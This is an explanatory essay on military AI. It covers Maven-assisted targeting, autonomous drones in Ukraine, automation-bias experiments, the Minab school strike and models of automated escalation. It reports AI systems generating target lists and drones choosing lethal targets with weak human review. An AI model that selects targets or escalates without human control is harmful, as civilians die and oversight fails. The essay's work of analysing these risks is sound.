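# Catastrophic misuse of AI in war and the case for precautionary restraint

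## Military AI and what counts as catastrophic misuse

Military artificial intelligence is software that does some of the work of fighting a war, such as sorting surveillance imagery, proposing targets, planning supply runs and steering drones in the last moments of flight. Armed forces have long wanted such machines. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (2023), count among the forerunners the sound-homing torpedoes of the Second World War and a logistics planner from the first Gulf War that, according to the US defence research agency, paid back thirty years of its spending on AI. The scale of use is newer. In 2026 the United States relied on an AI targeting platform in a large air campaign against Iran, and in Ukraine a drone that reportedly picked its own target killed three people at a petrol station.

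Some researchers, lawyers and governments fear that military AI could contribute to killing on a vast scale, or to a war between nuclear powers that neither side wanted. They argue for precautionary restraint, which means limiting or delaying a military use of AI because of a possible catastrophe of unknown probability. Their opponents reply that restraint also leads to deaths, and perhaps to lost wars. Much of the disagreement depends on what the software does in a given strike and what a person still does.

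### One strike, from sensor to weapon

Soldiers call the path from first sighting a target to destroying it the kill chain. Its six steps are detect, identify, recommend, approve, engage, and assess. In a hypothetical case, a missile launcher is parked under trees, and an American headquarters is using the Maven Smart System, the targeting and battle-management platform that Palantir supplies to the Pentagon.

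Detection is the first step and was Maven's original task. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), analysts had more drone footage than they could handle, and the Pentagon launched the project in 2017 to search it for objects that might appear only briefly. The software now also scans satellite feeds and flags, for example, a shape under trees. In the identification step, an image-recognition model assigns the shape to a category, such as "missile launcher", and other software can check the match against data from other sensors.

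Maven then weighs the aircraft and missiles within reach and recommends a set of options to the commander. Staff can use a language model to question the system in ordinary English. Before the Iran campaign, Maven and Anthropic's model Claude were reportedly used together to generate hundreds of possible targets, give their exact coordinates and rank them by importance. This account comes from Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), which relays the Washington Post's unnamed sources.

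In the approval step, an officer decides whether the target is lawful and worth hitting. The software has no formal part in this decision, although it has assembled most of the information the officer sees. In the engagement step, a crew fires a weapon, which may be a simple guided bomb or may carry its own recognition software. Finally, someone has to assess whether the launcher has been destroyed, and Maven helps again by analysing the results.

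A decision-support system is software that analyses data and proposes targets, assessments or courses of action to a human who decides. Maven is one, and it works in the first three steps and the last. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who have both worked on defence policy at the Pentagon, argue that decision-support systems are not weapons and that people who conflate the two end up writing rules for the wrong thing. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) would apply the same heightened oversight to any system that depends on modern machine learning and contributes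 to decisions about lethal force, even if it only gives advice. Horowitz and Kahn's terminology is more accurate, but the broader category makes more sense for someone worried about mass casualties, since a bad list of targets can kill as many people as a bad weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) takes a similarly broad view, treating the spread of modern AI into a wider set of military operations as the most urgent issue and autonomy itself as an older, more familiar concern.

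AI in nuclear warning belongs in a separate category. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, comprises the sensors, links and procedures through which nuclear forces receive warnings and orders. AI software in NC3 might help judge whether a signal is an incoming missile. Although this software doesn't strike targets itself, it can mislead a leader who has minutes to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

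### In the loop, on the loop

A human is in the loop when a person must approve each action, and on the loop when the machine acts and a person can stop it. The strike on the launcher had a human in the loop. A warship's close-in gun, which fires at incoming missiles faster than any sailor could, has at best a human on the loop.

These decades-old guns count as autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's definition, as do the Patriot air-defence system and some sea mines. The Hoover Institution (2025) points out that none of them contains AI in the modern sense. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that the American definition is functional and depends on the human's role in targeting, whatever the hardware. A weapon that relies heavily on AI may therefore not count as autonomous, because it still waits for a person's order.

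*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) shows that American policy does not require a human in the loop, though people often assume it does. The governing rule, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV.

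Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds something to hit, may switch between human-authorised and machine-run modes during a mission. A single label such as "human in the loop" therefore may not describe the whole mission, which is a problem for anything that relies on such labels. The most useful test is whether a person or the machine picked the particular object that the weapon hit. An operator who marked a truck picked the target, even if the drone tracked it through the final dive. If the operator marked only a district and the drone searched it for trucks, the drone picked the target.

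Whoever or whatever does the picking, international humanitarian law applies, the body of law that governs conduct in armed conflict. It has three central rules for attacks:

- Distinction: attackers must tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and may aim only at the former.
- Proportionality: they must not attack when they expect civilian harm that would be excessive for the military advantage they anticipate.
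- Precautions: they must take every feasible step to verify the target and spare civilians.

Each rule depends on someone knowing roughly what the weapon will hit. Anews observes in an explainer on the Geneva negotiations that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

### Misuse, malfunction and scale

Catastrophic misuse is the use of military AI in a way that causes mass casualties or major war, and it takes three forms. The simplest is deliberate mass killing, in which a government or armed group uses AI to kill a population. Unlawful use covers attacks that break the law of war but do not aim at extermination, such as a bombing campaign that follows a machine-generated target list its commanders know to be full of civilians. Reckless deployment means relying on a system beyond what it can reliably do. Simmons-Edler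 and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained in forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The commander who sends it there may intend no harm to anyone, but is at fault for taking a risk that testing would have exposed.

A malfunction during competent use is not misuse. If engineers tested a weapon for the conditions in which it fought, the crew followed procedure, and a component failed anyway, people may die and the state may owe compensation, but nobody misused the weapon. Misuse is harder to identify after a real strike. On the first day of the Iran war, an American missile hit a school in the city of Minab. Preliminary findings point to outdated coordinates from the Pentagon's intelligence agency, according to Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian digest of the American reporting. The digest adds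 that public satellite images had shown the building walled off from the neighbouring base since about 2017. Outsiders can't easily tell an honest mistake from a reckless failure to check until investigators learn who could have known of the error.

The Minab strike was also far smaller than what writers on global catastrophic risk, who study dangers to humanity as a whole, mean by a catastrophe. Iran says the strike killed 168 children; Bloomberg's report gives an estimate of 120. In an early and influential definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković held that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths, or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss, would. Maas and colleagues set a threshold between the two, of at least one million deaths, within minutes to several years, across several regions of the world. On Iran's count, it would take nearly 6,000 strikes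 like Minab to kill that many people, and they still would not meet the geographical condition if all the deaths were in one country.

Under that condition, a genocide that killed a million people within one state would fall short of a global catastrophe, though hardly anyone would hesitate to call it catastrophic. The notion of catastrophic misuse is therefore broader than the technical threshold, and vaguer, because there is no agreed number for "mass casualties". The threshold does help keep a sense of proportion. Most battlefield errors are tragedies confined to one building or one vehicle. To become catastrophic, an error has to repeat many times before anyone notices or set off a larger war. Maas and colleagues judged in 2023 that autonomous weapons alone were unlikely to reach their threshold in the near term, given production capacity and costs, and that AI combined with nuclear weapons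 had far more potential to do so.

### How wars grow

Escalation is any step that makes a conflict wider or more violent. It is deliberate when a government knows that the step is an escalation, as when it orders the bombing of an enemy capital to force a surrender after both sides had avoided bombing capitals.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately without realizing that the other will see the act as crossing a threshold. For example, an air force might destroy a radar to clear a path for its bombers. If the enemy also relies on that radar to warn of nuclear attack, it might wrongly conclude that one is on its way.

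Accidental escalation comes from an act that nobody in authority intended, such as a malfunction or an unauthorised strike. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe an armed machine on a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire. The two governments then have to respond to an exchange that no general chose.

The main reason to distinguish the terms is that the remedies differ. Better testing might have stopped the machine at the border, but it would not have helped with the radar, where every system worked.

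### What armies have in service in late 2026

Maven is the largest known deployment. About 50,000 people used it in January 2026. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that it had more than 100,000 users by September, and that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said it had helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That averages about one target every four minutes, and the first day's total was more than 1,000. The Pentagon has raised the contract's ceiling above a billion dollars, and in March its deputy secretary ordered officials to give the system a permanent place in the budget. Claude's future in Maven is less settled because President Trump told agencies, hours before the bombing began, to remove Anthropic's technology within six months.

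Figures like these measure output. Nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former State Department official Steven Feldstein says leaders had mistaken speed and scale for victory. Other former officials told O'Connor that the software mostly did what its makers built it to do, and that the people around it may have been unable to keep up.

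Other armies also have decision-support tools. Based on public data up to 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues list Israel's Lavender as deployed and China's ChatBIT as demonstrated. Several Ukrainian units are testing SPECTR, which predicts Russian moves and drafts options for commanders.

On the weapons side, the change is clearest in Ukraine. Mykhailo Fedorov, the country's former defence minister, says drones account for 95 percent of battlefield strikes (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). That figure covers all drones, not just autonomous ones. But both armies have a strong reason to add autonomy, because both jam the radio links that remote pilots depend on. The usual solution, described in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, is onboard software that recognises the target again and completes the attack when the link is lost.

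Some drones are more autonomous than others. The American-supplied Bumblebee has autonomous terminal guidance, which means that a human selects the target and the drone can carry out the rest of the attack alone, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. Ukraine's Hornet appears to go further. In *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (Teslova, 2026), a weapons analyst says that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area over 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto Russian military targets as they find them. If he is right, the Hornet is a fully autonomous weapon system.

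Russia seems to have crossed the same line between May and July. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* relays a New York Times report in which Ukrainian investigators said that Russia's earlier AI-guided drones generally needed a pilot to confirm the target, while those it tested over the Zaporizhzhia region in these months did not. One of them caused the deaths at the petrol station on July 6. Its operators had sent it to the general area, and the drone then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. In UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, the American military analyst Rob Lee says that the recognition software still makes a significant number of errors, but he expects Russia to build it into more munitions in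 2027.

On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the US military's scattered drone programmes and speed up their adoption. The command is still mostly a plan. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon aims to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027 and reach an initial operating capability by October 1. A new combatant command needs a statute, and a Senate committee included an authorisation in its defence bill in June (MeriTalk, *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*). However, the start-up money is to come from a separate bill whose passage is in doubt (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s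 new autonomous command*). Under the memo, the secretary can delegate authorities he already holds if the legislation does not pass. The command's remit also extends beyond autonomous systems, since many unmanned systems are still remotely piloted.

### What outsiders cannot see

The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Outsiders cannot check this. The revised targeting doctrine is unclassified but unpublished, and both the Pentagon and Palantir declined to discuss Maven's performance in Iran for Newsmax's explainer. Officials give out counts of users and targets, but not how many proposals officers rejected or how long anyone reviewed a proposal before approving it. Review time matters because a human is in the loop even if an officer only glances at a proposal before approving it.

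The evidence on drones is physical and in some ways better. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia recovered guidance computers from the wreckage and found that the drones had no communication antennas, which is a good reason to think that no pilot confirmed the strikes in flight. But the investigators belong to one side of the war, and wreckage cannot show what the crew knew about the petrol station before launch. There is less evidence for claims about how Russia plans its raids. The Ukrainian air force officer who sees signs of AI in them says its extent is hard to assess, and Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* describes his view as a personal assessment that has not been independently confirmed. Finding a munition on a battlefield also does not show whether a person or the software chose what it hit, if it can fly in either mode.

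## How human oversight of targeting fails

Suppose the software mistakes a farmer's grain truck under the trees for a launcher and recommends that an officer bomb it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, argue that policymakers have paid little attention to such software because they presume that a person remains in control. Whether the officer is in control depends on what he or she can do in the next few minutes.

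### From proposal to approval

The officer may believe the label without checking it properly. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to errors of commission, in which the user acts on wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which the user does nothing because the machine gave no warning. Reliable software can make this worse. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen the software identify two hundred launchers correctly may therefore check the next one less carefully.

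Even a more suspicious officer needs time to check targets, and armies buy this software largely to save time. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand support staff in the Iraq war. Much of the work this eliminated was presumably drudgery, but some of the people who used to do it might have noticed that a target was a grain truck.

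Whether a strike is lawful depends on technical details, such as whether the target identified as a truck is really a truck. This weakens the usual case for leaving those details to an AI system. As Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* sets it out, staff who do so can spend more time on larger matters, such as the legality of a strike.

Time is also of little use if the officer has nothing to check the proposal against. If the screen shows only the image that the software classified, the officer can only reexamine that image. A new photograph from another angle or a call to a nearby patrol could expose a mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that modern models are partly opaque, so an operator cannot reliably audit how the system arrived at "missile launcher", and that a model's performance may drift after deployment without operators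 noticing.

Finally, the officer is under pressure to approve proposals, because others are waiting in the queue and the commander wants targets. War on the Rocks (2026) calls this the triage trap and attributes it to institutions. In ordinary automation bias, the commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. When an institution rewards throughput and tempo, the options narrow long before the commander knows there is a choice to make. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV carried, the American targeting doctrine of April 2026 warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight, but also predicts that AI will increase the tempo of operations.

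### What experiments have found

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe the largest test of automation bias in a military setting, which used about 9,000 adult civilians in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using a few identifying features such as the shape of the tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds to decide and some features were partly or wholly hidden.

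After participants answered, they usually received a recommendation from a supposed team member and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was described as having undergone extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them, and whether its advice was right or wrong. Participants in a control condition received no advice.

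Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. How readily they followed the AI depended on their background in AI. People with the least knowledge, familiarity and experience had a 20 percent predicted chance of switching. That chance rose to 25 percent for people with a modest background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little learning makes people overconfident. The estimate for those with the most background rests on few people, though, since only 25 participants answered both questions of the AI knowledge quiz correctly.

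Two features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about soldiers. Switching measures reliance, but it counts people who sensibly took good advice along with those who followed bad advice. The participants were also poor at the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five during practice, where coin flips would average 2.5, and someone who is close to guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser. Horowitz and Kahn defended the lay sample by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in real life and that there was no reason to expect them to behave differently.

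Kahn and colleagues later found that future officers did behave differently. In May 2025, they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer by eye, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of trials, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. When the researchers kept only those trials with wrong advice and adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

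The cadets were no better at accepting correct advice from the AI, which both groups rejected in about 45 percent of trials. The researchers count these rejections as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it deserves trust, but concede that some participants may just have been confident in their first answer. They also cannot prove that military education explains the cadets' advantage.

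Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing, even though the experiment assigned right and wrong advice at random, so the description carried no information about accuracy. Kahn and colleagues interpret the switching as well-calibrated trust. The result is less comforting than they suggest, because trusting a system described as well tested is safe only if the testing was actually done.

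The design also made the cadets' job easier than an approving officer's, because they committed to their own answer before they saw the machine's. An officer reviewing a Maven proposal starts from the proposal. The experiment could detect only errors of commission, so it could not show what people miss when a system flags nothing.

The second recent experiment was *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. It used a more realistic tool, a close replica of a military targeting system, and tested it on 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel. According to Shereshevsky's summary in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if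 the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information closed the gap, and the team found no automation bias.

That result counts against the assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp whatever the machine proposes. Shereshevsky complains, with some justice, that legal scholars have repeated this assumption until it sounds like a finding, but he also calls the work a single study with clear limitations. When Schneier (2026) posted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, one of his readers wondered whether people who knew that researchers were watching took more care than they would in a war. A wary reviewer can also reject more of the machine's proposals without knowing which ones are wrong. Neither experiment reproduced the conditions of a staff in its first day of war, with hundreds of targets waiting and a commander asking for more.

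### Two shootdowns

Misplaced trust in machines and misplaced distrust of them had both killed people long before Maven existed. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and, ten days later, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the two accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that distinguishes friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. In their account, an error in an automated decision aid set off a combination of human and machine failures, and an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings contributed.

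Fifteen years earlier, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake, failing to rely on accurate data from their ship's computer. On July 3, 1988, in the Persian Gulf, they shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected its output under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry found more narrowly that the recorded data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while men in the control room reported a fighter descending towards them.

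Teaching officers to distrust machines is the most obvious remedy. It might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner shot down by the Vincennes. Officers need to know when the machine is likely to be wrong, and that requires information from a source other than the machine.

### Gaza

The best-known claim that human review failed under the volume of targets concerns Israel's war in Gaza. Press reports described two decision-support systems, the Gospel, which proposed buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender, which marked people as suspected militants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier's blog, reports that Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign and that many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. The figures come from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers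 who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call in 2024.

The Israeli military rejected this account at the time. It said it did not use AI to identify terrorists, and that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and did not list people approved for attack. It also said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently.

Some outside researchers also doubt the early account of 20-second reviews. Kahn and colleagues, relying on later reporting by the Washington Post, think it was likely incorrect and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept. That would mean the operators did not show automation bias, but it would not make the targeting any safer. A commander who accepts a low confidence level deliberately accepts a high chance of error for every name on the list. As with Maven, outsiders lack the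 records of review times and rejections that would show which account is closer to the truth.

Shereshevsky thinks the greater danger is the number of targets AI can generate, and that this danger would remain even if every target were lawful. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but doesn't require them, and armies have always left many alone, out of mercy or prudence or because they could not find or reach them. In his illustration, a human-led process identifies a hundred legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system generates fifty a day. An army stops to think about what it is doing when it runs out of targets, but with such a system it might never run out. Shereshevsky presents this as theory and offers no data.

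### Minab

The two Tomahawk missiles that hit the elementary school in Minab on February 28, 2026 killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children (Los Angeles Times, *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, 2026). President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and the United States has still not publicly accepted responsibility, but the evidence that it fired the missiles is strong. An initial American military inquiry found that US forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). Weapons analysts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not possess (Zee News, *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*).

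How the school became a target is less certain, because the Pentagon has not released its full investigation. Most of what the public knows comes from officials who took part in the investigation and spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, whose account the Los Angeles Times carried. Many other outlets have repeated this account, which makes it look better confirmed than it is.

In that account, the error began in a database where American intelligence had listed the site years earlier as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. That was once true of the land, but satellite images showed new walls between the school and the base and, by 2018, playground markings. At least one analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main database that informs targeting, where the old label stayed.

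In February 2026, planners had to assemble a long list of targets for an overwhelming first day of strikes. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with the outdated label, and it ended up among the recommended targets for that day. Maven helped cut much of the work on target lists from hours to several minutes. Some personnel at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials do not know why. Palantir told Bloomberg, whose report the Los Angeles Times carried, that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying intelligence deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

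If the officials are right, this was an error of omission, which the West Point experiment could not test. Staff took the absence of a warning as reassurance, though the system was apparently not designed to warn them. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work says the new functions have already caught some anomalies.

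No one from the teams that assess the danger to civilians reviewed the Minab site. Defense Secretary Hegseth had cut those teams by roughly 90 percent, and Central Command's own team had gone from ten people to one. The review was not mandatory but had become routine, and the officials do not know whether it would have caught the mistake.

According to the officials, over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, but they have not said that software misidentified the building. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that no reporting so far shows software choosing the school as a target by itself, and Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says that humans kept the final authority. The account also does not establish whether Maven's ranking or a person's choice put Minab on the first day's list. An all-human staff working from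 the same database at the same speed could have made the same mistake.

United Nations investigators found that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that the failure "went beyond negligence". Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that they saw reasonable grounds to believe the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Their finding is not binding, and it does not depend on what the software did, because the attacker has a duty to verify a target whatever tools its staff use.

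### What volume does to review

A simple formula shows why a tolerable error rate can become intolerable as the list of targets grows:

wrongful strikes = proposals × error rate × share missed by review

In a hypothetical example, a headquarters receives 50 strike proposals a day, 10 percent of them are wrong, and reviewers catch half of the wrong ones. The result is 50 × 0.10 × 0.5, or 2.5 wrongful strikes a day. If software raises the number of proposals to 1,000 a day with the same error rate, and hurried reviewers catch only a tenth of the wrong ones, the result is 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.9, or 90 wrongful strikes a day.

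Wrongful strikes have risen 36-fold because the number of proposals has grown twentyfold and the share of errors that slip through has nearly doubled. A spokesman could hide this without lying by citing the share of strikes that hit a proper target, which falls only from about 95 to 91 percent if the army attacks everything the reviewers let through.

The example assumes that officers catch a smaller share of errors when they review more proposals, which is plausible because they have less time for each. Ten officers who each spend eight hours a day on review have 4,800 minutes between them, or 96 minutes for each of 50 proposals and less than five for each of 1,000. To keep wrongful strikes at 2.5 a day with 1,000 proposals, they would have to catch 97.5 percent of the errors. If they still caught half, the software's error rate would have to be 0.5 percent.

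More reviewers would help catch some errors but not others. The formula assumes that a careful person could find any mistake given enough time. At Minab, a reviewer who spent all day with the main database would still have read that the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard. Reviewers will miss nearly all errors of that kind until someone checks another source. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg, in the report that NDTV carried, that more AI could help, for instance by automatically comparing targets with public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies for a person to examine. This seems right, provided the comparison uses different data and the person has time to examine the flag.

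### Whether people do better without it

Defenders of these systems reply, correctly, that people without AI also kill the wrong people. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians after a misidentification, which the Air Force's inspector general attributed largely to confirmation bias and poor communication. No army has ever had a flawless human staff, so critics should compare Maven with staffs that make mistakes.

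Suppose an unaided staff makes 50 proposals a day, gets 20 percent of them wrong and catches half of the errors. This leads to five wrongful strikes a day. If software cut the error rate to 5 percent and the army still made 50 proposals, there would be 2.25 wrongful strikes a day, even if reviewers caught only a tenth of the errors. If the army used the same software to make 1,000 proposals, with the same rate of review errors, there would be 45. The software's defenders may therefore be right that it makes each proposal less likely to lead to a wrongful strike, but the population under attack could still be worse off.

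They also answer that an army without such software might destroy just as much by cruder means, or fight for longer. Shereshevsky treats this as an open question, at least for urban wars between bitter enemies, where states without decision-support systems might still attack as widely as human capacity allowed. The broader claim that AI makes war more precise depends on the same comparison between war with and without AI, and that comparison is missing.

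An exercise could supply part of this evidence. Two groups of experienced targeting staff would receive the same intelligence files, but only one group would have the software. The organisers would plant known errors in the files, including stale records like the one at Minab. Both groups would work first at an ordinary pace and then at the pace of the first day of the Iran war. The organisers would count the wrong targets each group approved, per proposal and per day, and the sound targets it rejected. The experiments on cadets and Israeli personnel measured how individuals respond to advice, which is only one part of oversight.

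Learning what happens in a real campaign would require independent investigators to audit a random sample of strikes prepared with and without AI, comparing those with similar targets and intelligence. Studying only notorious failures would not reveal the error rate for either group. The Pentagon could run the exercise with staff and software it already has, but the audit would require much more openness than it has shown over the Minab school strike. Its officials intend to withhold the report on that strike until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

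## How automated forces could widen a conflict

A conflict widens only if somebody responds, so a bad target list can kill thousands of people without bringing another country into the war. Armies are automating part of the response as well as the targeting. The fear is that this could lead to a "flash war", in which two automated forces meet for the first time in a crisis and react to each other faster than people can intervene.

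No flash war has ever happened. Those who worry about one argue mostly by analogy with markets and industrial accidents, while skeptics point mostly to eighty years of crises in which leaders nearly always kept control.

### Two boats in a strait

In a made-up example, two rival navies patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed boats. The first navy's boats approach any vessel they cannot identify. The second navy's boats switch on a targeting radar when an unidentified vessel comes close. The first navy's software treats a targeting radar as the start of an attack and jams it. The second navy's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and the first navy's boats fire back.

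Each navy tested its own boats for months and found nothing wrong, and each rule is defensible on its own. But the navies could not test their two sets of rules together, because neither would share its software with the other. An officer watching from shore might realise that the exchange began when a boat approached to take a look, but if the exchange lasts forty seconds, he will probably realise this only after it has ended.

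Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, warns that wars might be "fought and decided at algorithmic speed" while people watch a spiral they started and cannot control. She adds that hackers could trigger the first wrong move. She offers no data on how likely these outcomes are.

### The stock market analogy

The usual analogy for automated escalation is the American "flash crash" of May 6, 2010. That afternoon a fund company's program began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about 4.1 billion dollars, at a pace tied to trading volume and without regard to price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second stretch, according to the regulators' joint report, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The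 Dow Jones index was down nearly 1,000 points at its low and recovered about two thirds of that by the close.

The analogy holds in one important respect. The selling program did what its owner had set it to do, and the trouble came from its interaction with other firms' programs.

The comparison with the crash fails when it comes to how the crash ended. All the firms traded that contract on one exchange, which halted trading in it for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. No one has that kind of control over the strait, and a sinking can't be undone. Rival states do have hotlines and agreements on handling incidents, but these require people on both sides to have time to talk.

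The analogy with automated trading also exaggerates the danger in some ways. A trading program can place thousands of orders a second at almost no cost, whereas a missile takes minutes to arrive and a small boat carries only a few. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), argues that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that war may not provide, and that the uncertainty of war tends to frustrate ambitious automation. Traders share a standard contract and a visible price, while automated boats must deal with sea clutter and an enemy trying to fool them. If Lindsay is right, militaries will find it harder to automate whole operations than the flash war story assumes, though the systems they do field will still make mistakes.

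### Replies and counter-replies

A simple model shows what has to be true for the clash in the strait to grow. The numbers are illustrative, and the model assumes that each reply is a fixed multiple, r, of the one before:

level after n replies = starting level × rⁿ

An exchange of attacks escalates if r, the size of each reply relative to the last, is above one, and dies down if r is below one. Thirty replies multiply the level of violence about 237-fold if r is 1.2, but reduce it to about 4 percent of its starting level if r is 0.9.

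Neither side controls r alone. Suppose the first navy answers every attack with 1.5 times the force it received, and the second answers with 0.7 times. Each pair of replies multiplies the level of force by 1.5 × 0.7, or 1.05, so the clash still grows even though the second navy always answers with less force than it received. If the second navy answered with 0.6 times, the product would be 0.9 and the clash would fade. A navy therefore can't determine whether a clash would grow by testing only its own boats.

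In 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs accidentally drove up the price of a textbook on flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival's program set its price at about 1.27 times the first seller's. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, watched the price climb from about $2 million to $23.7 million over ten days. Each program made sense on its own, since the first seller wanted to be slightly cheaper and the second probably meant to buy the first one's copy and resell it.

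The faster forces reply to each other, the more replies they exchange before a person can step in. Suppose commanders need five minutes to grasp what is happening and order a halt, and each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the last. Crews who need a minute for each reply will have exchanged five, and the fighting will have reached about 2.5 times its starting level. Software that replies every ten seconds will have exchanged thirty, raising the fighting to about 237 times that level. But speed alone does not decide whether a clash grows. If each reply were 0.9 times as strong as the last, the faster systems would calm the clash sooner, bringing it to 4 percent of its starting level after five minutes, compared with 59 percent for the crews.

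Speed may still raise r indirectly. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz points out that people who have to decide fast rely more on snap judgments, but also that software that spots an attack sooner can give leaders more time to think. Slow systems can escalate too. The booksellers' programs changed prices only about once a day, and the price still reached millions because neither seller was paying attention.

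A navy could require its automated boats to stop and ask a human after three replies. If each reply were 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the exchange would then escalate only about 1.7-fold. As long as the other side's boats fire only when fired upon, one navy can end the exchange this way without any agreement. However, it must leave the last shot unanswered, and an enemy who learns of the limit might exploit it.

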